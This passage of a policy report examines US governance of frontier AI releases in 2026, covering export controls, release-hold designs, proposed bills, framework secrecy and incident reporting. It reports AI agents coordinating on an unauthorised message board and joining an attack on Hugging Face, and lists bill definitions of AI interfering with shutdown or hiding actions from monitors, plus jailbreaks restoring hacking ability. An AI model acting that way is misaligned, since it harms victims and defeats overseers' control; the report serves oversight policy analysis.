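| Security start-up | Passes if it can protect the model; has to report flaws to software makers before selling advice about them | Depends on whether it knows the developer or has well-known investors |
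| Open-source maintainer | Qualifies because so many systems use the program; needs a secure account run by a foundation or the developer | Possible if the program is famous, unlikely if it isn't |
| Allied central bank | Passes on the four criteria, but needs a separate rule on foreign applicants | Depends on relations between the two governments that month |

The bank does well under either system. Published criteria matter most for the cooperative, the start-up and the maintainer, because they give each a way to get access without relying on contacts. The proposed criteria are incomplete in the central bank's case, because the memo doesn't explain how nationality should count.

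Meeting the criteria wouldn't determine who gets access first. If the developer could support only one new partner in the first week, the volunteer should probably get the place, along with paid help to write patches. Repairing the compression program would protect the two banks, the hospitals and the cooperative, whereas the large bank's team could repair only its own systems.

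## Who decides whether a model is released

The White House says that developers decide whether to release a model after testing. However, in June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch, and officials persuaded OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for 13 days.

### Five designs

A framework can give the government no say in a release, the whole decision, or something in between. The table describes a well-built version of each of five designs, from weakest to strongest.

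| Design | Who decides | Standard | Burden of proof | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government only learns | Developer | The developer's own | None, though the developer must report truthfully | Nothing to appeal |
| Government advises | Developer, after hearing the testers' recommendations | Published criteria for recommendations | Testers have to persuade; a developer that disagrees explains why | A chance to correct errors before publication |
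| Government may request a staged release | Developer, which can refuse | Written reasons for starting with few users | Officials have to justify the request | Refusal, if officials can't punish it |
| Government may impose a temporary hold | A named official, then a court | Grounds listed in law | Government | Fast court review, with an end date unless the court extends the hold |
| Release needs a licence | A licensing agency | A safety standard set by law | Developer | Within the agency, then in court |

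Under the three weaker designs, the developer can always launch, but ignoring the government may still carry legal and commercial risks. Testers' written advice against a launch could become evidence if someone sues over an attack. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that a voluntary framework with many participants could become a standard of care, meaning the level of caution that courts and customers expect from everyone.

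Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The developer would only have to file the statement, which covers matters such as the company's owners, offices and contacts, and pay a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but it would not give the government a say in whether a model is released. It would help the government learn who is building these models.

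A hold and a licence differ most when officials do nothing, because the model then launches under a hold but not under a licence. Licensing officials have a reason to be slow, since people will blame them for approving a dangerous model but may never notice the benefits lost by delaying a safe one. A hold has the opposite weakness. Officials must assemble a case before launch day, so a dangerous model may launch because they had too little time to prove the danger.

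### Where the US system fits

Executive Order 14409 lets the government learn about a model and help choose its first users. It doesn't provide for the government to recommend whether the model should be released, or to delay or refuse its release.

The order gives companies no enforceable rights. In the Federal Register text, its disclaimer of licensing limits only what section 3 authorises and does not affect agencies' other powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls ten days later without violating the order. Its letter to Anthropic took the legal form of a licence requirement for giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

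The government has used several approaches in one year. It requested a staged release of GPT-5.6. It imposed something like a hold on Fable, without setting an end date or giving detailed reasons. Its role in the September launches is unknown.

### The argument that this is licensing

The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. It says the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. On this view, the export controls on Anthropic serve as an implicit threat to every other developer, even when an official who asks for a delay doesn't mention them.

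Others with differing views on regulation reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, who generally wants less regulation, wrote for FAI in late June that events had confirmed his early criticism of the order. Transformer, which supports a government power to block unsafe models, called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights is more positive and regards the NSA's benchmark as the basis for a workable mandatory regime, even though the order rules one out.

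The administration says the scheme is voluntary, and a White House official again denied in mid-July that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). David Sacks defended the action against Fable by describing export controls as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

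On that account, the June order was more like a product recall than a licence. The US government can order a recall of a defective car, although carmakers don't need its approval to sell each new model. The comparison fits Fable reasonably well, since Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic added a new filter. It doesn't fit GPT-5.6, which officials asked OpenAI to restrict before launch without publicly identifying a defect.

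A better test of de facto licensing is what happens to a developer that refuses. Anthropic reportedly refused to delay or withdraw Fable and lost the product within days. That is only one case, but every other developer saw it, and OpenAI agreed to limits two weeks later. The term "de facto licensing" therefore fits what happened in June, but the evidence from the autumn is much weaker.

Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to apply export controls to other models with similar cyber abilities. Those reports weaken the claim that officials had created a general licensing system, but strengthen the suspicion that they were singling out Anthropic.

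### What export-control law allows

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The bureau's power to send these letters is well established, but Rozenshtein describes Fable as the first case in which the government used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

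The legal question is what the developer exports when someone uses its model. The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. Giving them to a foreign employee in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Ordinary customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff, including researchers who might have been needed to fix the jailbreak.

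It is harder to tell whether the regulations cover the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building a controlled cyberweapon might qualify. But this theory would more easily justify blocking those instructions than blocking every answer the model gives. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter named the two models but no controlled items that their answers might help someone build.

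The government's weakest argument is that remote use is itself an export. The Harvard essay gives several reasons to doubt it:

- In 2016 the bureau explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology doesn't count as releasing it.
- The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations.
- Deemed exports exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code.

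Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing. This argument has some merit, but the rule on object code suggests that it isn't enough for copying to be possible if it is also laborious. The House also seems to have seen a gap in the law, because in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology.

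Another problem with the letter is that one of the rules it cited concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the restriction covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security, which seems a better fit but doesn't settle whether remote use is an export.

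Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but unsettled, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. He wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so his analysis rests on less information than the essay's. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may make the case moot.

Judicial review would be limited. The 2018 act exempts most of the bureau's decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies, although a company can still argue that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution.

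Export law is also poorly suited to deciding whether the American public gets a model. Anthropic lacked good nationality checks, but a developer that had them could have kept serving every American user, including any criminals.

### Why a mandatory permit needs a statute

The president can't create a licensing system by executive order alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Executive Order 14409 cites no particular statute for its framework. The "chokepoint" article in Just Security applies the 1952 ruling to AI and predicts that courts would block any mandatory permit without a plausible statutory basis.

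An administration might look to an old law for the authority to refuse a release. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers, but the act's power to gather information from industry is a weak legal basis for refusing a release. The Supreme Court has also required clear authority from Congress when agencies claim powers of great economic and political importance, as in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

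Congress could almost certainly require licenses for commercial AI services, as it does for drugs and nuclear plants, as long as the law respected the Constitution. The main constitutional dispute is about free speech.

### What the First Amendment may protect

Some of the law is settled. The First Amendment protects research papers, so courts would probably strike down a scheme that required scientists to get official approval before publishing ordinary AI research. When the government does require permission for speech, officials need narrow and definite standards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and must either license the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and that the court must decide promptly.

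These limits apply even when officials call a request voluntary. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats to coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. An official who threatened a developer over its model's political answers could therefore violate the First Amendment even without issuing an order.

Whether a model or its answers count as speech is much less certain. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the answers are speech, not conduct, and that treating them as speech is better than letting the government choose what AI may say. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system that licenses them should include First Amendment protections anyway. These are scholars' and advocates' arguments,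 and the Supreme Court hasn't settled either question.

Earlier rulings on computer code suggest how courts might treat limits on releasing a model. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. By the same reasoning, the government would have a better case for restricting a model that can break into a bank's computers than one that criticises the president.

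The uncertainty also affects which law could be used. The Treasury's sanctions statute covers some cloud services, but Congress barred its use to control "informational materials." According to the Harvard essay, sanctions are therefore an even weaker legal basis than export controls.

Londoño (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. A temporary hold with listed grounds and fast court review would answer much of this criticism. It would also come close to the *Freedman* rules, so it would be more likely to be upheld than an open-ended licence if courts later decided that models are speech.

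### Proposals for a lawful power to stop a release

#### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would make evaluation compulsory but leave the release decision to the developer. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before launch. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't approve or block the model. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could launch without penalty.

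In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint of the same title, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI can keep up with their releases. The blueprint also never defines "severe risk", on which several of its duties depend. Both criticisms are fair, though a larger budget could fix the capacity problem. But even a fully staffed CAISI couldn't stop a developer from releasing a model despite its warning.

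Anthropic wants the government to have that power. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) lists four violations that would let an agency act:

1. The developer hasn't completed or published the required reports and independent evaluations.
2. The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

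The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic offers several safeguards that lawmakers could choose from. One would require the agency to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, though it could issue provisional orders for imminent dangers, which would lapse unless a court upheld them. Another would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk.

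That last limit makes political abuse harder but could prevent officials from acting on a real danger. If the NSA had secret evidence that a model could disable a power grid, the agency would have to wait for the developer or the evaluator to reach the same conclusion. Letting a government body be the evaluator, which Anthropic suggests as a long-term goal, would reduce this problem but weaken the protection against political abuse. Under the framework's strictest version, Amazon's report on Fable wouldn't have justified an order unless it had led the developer or an evaluator to find a significant catastrophic risk.

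Anthropic's text describes something closer to a power to impose holds than to a licence. It doesn't require the agency to approve each model before launch, despite comparisons with aircraft certification. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The framework would cover only developers that pass thresholds for both computing power and money, but Anthropic could still benefit if the rules discouraged new competitors from growing that large.

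#### The Center for American Progress

The Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the restriction. It doesn't propose a safety standard or a limit on how long a restriction could last.

A congressional override is hard to design. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can't cancel an executive decision with a vote of one or both chambers alone. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto, so lifting a restriction the president was determined to keep would take two-thirds of each chamber. Congress could avoid this by making every restriction expire after a fixed period unless a new law extended it.

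The Center's most useful proposal is to apply these protections "regardless of the authority used". Otherwise, even if Congress created a carefully limited power to hold releases, officials could keep using export-control letters because they are easier.

#### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill doesn't require approval before each launch. Developers would publish a report on a new model no later than its release. The largest developers would also hire licensed private verifiers to judge whether the developers were controlling catastrophic risks and to report at least every six months. A verifier could lose its licence if a model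 it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

The government's power to stop a model is separate from this routine. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of "imminent" includes "present or impending" risks, so the scope of this power would depend largely on how officials and courts interpreted "impending".

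Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced another bill the same day. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), its sponsors describe it as a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is narrower, because it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an order only after determining that an incident had already occurred outside testing.

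Such incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, or doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Read literally, the definition could cover quite minor misbehaviour by an AI agent, but a dangerous result in a laboratory test would not qualify.

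The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Disobeying could cost $20 million a day. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress. These rights are much clearer than those Anthropic had in June, but the bill would be of little use for deciding whether to release a new model.

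In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its introduction. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although its sponsors can reintroduce it.

### What a release standard could say

Under a standard based on absolute risk, the test is whether a model is too dangerous as released, regardless of what else is on the market. Anthropic's fourth violation uses this standard. The standard's weakness is that it can keep one model off the market while attackers use an equally capable one from a competitor.

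A standard based on added risk compares a new model with those already available. Anthropic's defence of Fable in June relied on this comparison. Blocking a model does little good if attackers can do the same harm with existing ones. But developers could gradually increase the risk across the whole market by releasing models that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the models available on a certain date.

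The FRONTIER Act's text leaves it unclear whether a developer could rely on such a comparison. The Act counts help with weapons only if it "is not publicly available", so a developer might be able to point to a rival's public model. But the Act also has a separate exclusion for information people can already find elsewhere, which applies only if the other source isn't a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the same broad kind). Pointing to a textbook would therefore clearly help the developer's case, but pointing to a Chinese chatbot might not.

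Regulators could instead judge whether a model's safeguards are adequate, for instance by limiting how often a known jailbreak may succeed. This test gives the developer something specific to fix, but it can be too strict for a weak model, whose jailbreaks do little harm. It also works poorly for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's protections are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits but might cause a $20 billion disaster. If officials multiplied probability by size, they could accept almost a 25% chance of the disaster. The bill doesn't require that calculation, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the risk either. Lawmakers could add a limit that applies however large the commercial benefits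 are.

### One test result under all five designs

Suppose a developer plans to release a model to the public on day 30 of a government review. On day 20, testers report that:

- without safeguards, the model took over a simulated power company's network in 5 of 10 attempts, while the best public model did so in 3 of 10;
- a jailbreak restored the new model's full hacking ability in 20 of 100 attempts, about as often as similar methods work on the public model;
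- the developer can block nearly all uses of the jailbreak, but the fix won't be ready until day 35.

An attacker using the jailbreak would succeed about 10% of the time (20% × 50%). Ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success, unless the developer banned the attacker first.

Suppose the absolute-risk standard allows a 2% chance of success per attempt and the safeguards standard allows a jailbreak to work 5% of the time. The model fails both until day 35. The added-risk standard requires the model to be no more dangerous than public models. The table shows when the public would get the model, assuming a licensing agency needs five days to check the fix.

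| Design | Absolute-risk or safeguards standard | Added-risk standard |
|---|---|---|
| Government only learns | Day 30, with the jailbreak still working | Day 30 |
| Government advises | Day 30 or 35; the developer chooses and explains | Probably day 30, because testers can't show an increase |
| Government may request a staged release | Day 35, with partners starting on day 30, if the developer agrees | Probably day 30, because officials have little basis for a request |
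| Government may impose a temporary hold | Day 35, when the fix is ready | Day 30, because the government can't prove an increase |
| Release needs a licence | Day 40, after the agency checks the fix | No date yet, because the developer can't prove there is no increase |

The burden of proof matters most in the last column. The new model did better by 20 percentage points, but with only 10 attempts per model, a rough 95% confidence interval is from 22 points worse to 62 points better. That range is too wide for either side to prove its case, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses. The testers would need about 93 attempts with each model to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 20 points, so a framework should require enough testing before anyone relies on an added-risk standard.

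The weaker designs still have some value. Even if the government can only learn the result, it can warn power companies on day 20, ten days before launch. A staged release would let those companies use the model for five days before the public can, whereas a complete hold would deny them access too.

If the fix failed, the temporary hold would eventually expire unless officials persuaded a court to extend it. Under a licence, the model would stay unreleased until the developer found a fix that worked. Under the other three designs, the developer could release the model with the jailbreak still working.

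## Publishing the rules and checking how they are applied

When officials can delay a launch, or persuade a developer to delay it, outsiders need a way to check whether every developer gets the same treatment. The US framework gives them very little information for doing so. Its text is only seven pages long, and the administration has refused to release any of it.

### Who has seen the framework

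A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. On 4 August, officials went through the document with industry staff at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present.

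Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* reports that officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies in the room have had to rely largely on memory. Some still didn't know how to approach the government or who would review their models. Being invited therefore gave these companies less of an advantage over the others than it might seem.

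The executive order classifies the benchmarking process and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. It also doesn't require officials to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. A White House official's only explanation was that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". But officials also told companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor.

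### Requests for the text

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued them on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argued that the request was urgent because Congress would soon decide whether to extend the liability protections behind Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.

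On 9 September, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to President Trump, praising his administration's work on AI but asking it to publish the framework. Stan reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right signed the letter. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana, pressed the White House later that month for more AI oversight in general. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democrats asked about the framework again in early October.

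The lawsuit seemed more promising at first. By mid-September the government had produced 132 pages, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The two sides had reached an agreement that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on 30 October ONCD refused to release any of the 30 records officials had found.

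The refusal came with an index describing each record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it:

- **The framework:** a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- **Legal authority:** a seven-page draft of the executive order from 24 May, which includes a discussion with Justice Department lawyers.
- **Trusted partners:** 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling developers which partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

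The messages about partners date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were still clearing partners by name more than six weeks after they finished the framework. The index doesn't identify the models or the partners, but it is good evidence that the practice OpenAI objected to in June had continued.

ONCD gave several legal grounds for refusing, some stronger than others. It claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but the national security exemption protects only classified information, and in August the White House official had described the framework as unclassified, though someone may have classified it later. ONCD also cited the exemption for internal advice and presidential communications. The advice part fits poorly with a finished policy that officials had already shown to companies. The exemption for confidential business information is more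 convincing for the partner lists, which officials derived from developers' customer lists.

The law also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. ONCD says there is no such part. For the framework, that is hard to believe, since the executive order has already published some of what it should contain, such as the 30-day limit. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

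### What needs to stay secret

There are good reasons for secrecy, though no official has set them out fully in public. A foreign intelligence service that knew which companies had an unreleased model could target the one with the weakest security and steal its login credentials. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. Companies might also tell officials less about their models if they expected the information to be published.

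These are good reasons to protect the tests, the threshold, the names of current partners and any unfixed flaws, but they don't justify hiding the procedure. A spy gains almost nothing from knowing how many days a developer has to appeal. Protect Democracy accepts this distinction and isn't asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. One source told Axios that the framework's definition of a covered model basically amounts to officials telling companies "you know what I mean", so the definition may not reveal much anyway.

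The argument about candour is harder to dismiss, because a voluntary scheme needs companies to trust it. But secrecy can also discourage companies from joining. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to.

Jake Taylor, who was responsible for establishing CAISI, wants the government to create public, standardised testing tools. According to *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026), he argues that the benefit of trusted, independent standards outweighs any risk of helping adversaries. That is a good argument for publishing methods and sample tasks, but not the real test questions.

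The table suggests who should see each kind of information.

| Information | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and exact threshold | Testers and auditors with clearance; each developer sees its own result | Developers could train for the test |
| Flaws that testers find | The company that can fix them, then the public | Attackers could use them before the repair |
| Names of partners | Officials, the developer and auditors; the public after general availability | Thieves could target their logins |
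| Criteria for partners, and numbers by sector | Everyone | Organisations need to know whether to apply |
| Time limits, decision-makers and appeals | Everyone | Developers can't use rights they don't know about |
| Reasons for a restriction | The developer immediately; the public in summary after a fix | Others can check for equal treatment |
| Legal authority | Everyone | Courts and Congress can't check a power that nobody has identified |

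Delaying publication of the names does little harm because some partners, such as BT and Fifth Third, have already identified themselves. The Fable dispute also shows that reasons can be published safely once a developer has fixed the problem. After blocking Amazon's jailbreak, Anthropic described it in general terms without giving attackers instructions.

### Effects on those outside the room

*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (Rothrock, 2026), a sworn statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, gives the most detailed account of harm. Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes litigation software. He says the company lost access to Fable 5 without notice in June, during four large projects, and that the interruption lasted 18 days. Legion dropped its legal challenge when Commerce lifted the controls.

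The June export-control order caused that loss, not the framework. Rothrock's comments about the framework are mostly about risk. He doesn't know whether to move engineers from product development to building backups in case another model suddenly becomes unavailable. All of Legion's software developers except him are in Canada, so a new restriction on foreign nationals could end their access. He also can't find out whether competitors have early access. These are reasonable worries for a small company, and publishing the rules would settle some of them, even if the rules were strict.

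The best-documented problem for smaller and open-source developers is that officials left most of them out of the August briefing, though Forlini's sources saw some smaller companies there. Nolan reports a further fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", even though the framework doesn't cover open ones. Nobody has yet pointed to a customer who switched for this reason.

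Researchers can't tell whether government testers look for the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach, so they may repeat the testers' work or miss a gap in it. An article published by the AI Now Institute argues from leaked details that the framework misses many core safety concerns, but outsiders can't confirm this without the framework's text. Hendrix, who edits Tech Policy Press, wants to investigate whether access has favoured political insiders or donors. He doesn't claim that it has, but he says reporters can't find out.

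In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. It is unknown whether the framework itself calls for this. When Axios asked in August about foreign access, the EU declined to comment and Britain didn't respond.

### What outsiders would need to judge the scheme

Publishing the rules would not show whether officials follow them. An annual report could cover that without revealing any secrets, if it gave:

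1. the number of models that developers submitted, and how many the NSA director designated as covered;
2. the length of each review, including any wait for the designation;
3. every restriction, with its reason, its legal basis and the official responsible;
4. the number of organisations that applied for early access, how many succeeded, and the results of appeals;
5. the number of serious flaws that testers found and developers fixed before launch;
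6. serious incidents after launch, and whether testers had seen the danger coming.

The third item should include informal requests. A report that counted only formal orders would have left out the restriction on GPT-5.6.

The report should list each review because averages can hide the worst delays. Suppose officials complete 20 reviews in a year, and 18 take 12 days each while two take 60. The average is 16.8 days, well under the 30-day limit, but two developers waited twice the limit. If both were critics of the administration, that would matter more than the average. Readers could probably identify the models, but that would do little harm a few months after launch.

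The sixth item comes closest to measuring whether the reviews work, but it must be interpreted carefully. A year without incidents might mean that testers caught every danger, or that the models weren't very dangerous. Incidents that testers failed to predict would be more informative, because testers could learn from each one what to add to their tests.

Someone also has to check the secret parts. An auditor with a security clearance could sample past decisions and see whether models with similar scores got similar treatment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would be more independent of the White House than an agency's own inspector general. Congress might have to guarantee the office access to the NSA's records.

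A quicker improvement would be to let CAISI publish again. According to Gizmodo, officials ordered the June pause in its public reports to last while they put the executive order into effect. But CAISI still wasn't publishing its research in November, three months after officials finished the framework.

### Reporting incidents

The framework that officials showed companies in August has no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by unreleased models. The need for one was already clear in July, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. According to Axios, Congress hasn't passed a law on reporting such incidents, state laws don't cover the Hugging Face breach, and the industry has no formal process of its own.

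OpenAI voluntarily disclosed a great deal in this case. On 26 August, about six weeks after the breach, it published a 37-page technical report on what happened and why its safeguards failed. Two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation and published their own analysis the same day. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, they found from about 1,300 transcripts that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. This is an excellent standard for a public report, but another company could legally have published nothing.

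The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators without undue delay. The European code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, such as two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. However, the public may never see these reports. It is also less clear how far the duty extends to a model still in internal testing, as at least one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was.

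An American rule could combine the two approaches. A developer would privately notify CAISI and any victims within a few days, then publish an account once it had fixed the problem, or after perhaps 60 days at the latest. The rule should cover unreleased models and government testers. UK AISI's tests also reached real people and organisations in July, and an agency may be as reluctant as a company to publicise its own mistakes.

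### The September accord

The administration took its main step towards outside checking on 29 September, when President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accord contained safety promises but no dates, and that a company faces no penalty for breaking its promises.

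A White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is overseeing the work. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in October. On 3 December, its leaders and the companies agreed on the first deadlines for what *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls a "nonbinding accord".

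By 31 December 2026, each company is due to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. The companies also promised a plan by then for technical safeguards in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, according to *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set January dates for reviews by their boards, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

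The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so at first the auditors may have no common standard to check against. The companies also had only four weeks from the announcement to hire auditors, which favours firms they already know.

Two weeks before the signing, ARI (2026) and other groups had asked the Senate to make audits mandatory and independent. The accord doesn't make them mandatory. Its auditors come from outside the companies, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one it finds too critical. The accord also leaves out Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI.

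Even excellent auditors would fill only part of the gap, because they check the companies and not the government. They won't tell a rejected applicant why it failed, or reveal whether the NSA applied the same threshold to OpenAI and Anthropic. They could still help if each one recorded when the government received a model, how long it kept it and what limits officials requested. Combining the records from six companies would allow a first comparison of how officials treat different developers, provided the framework's confidentiality terms let the auditors publish it.
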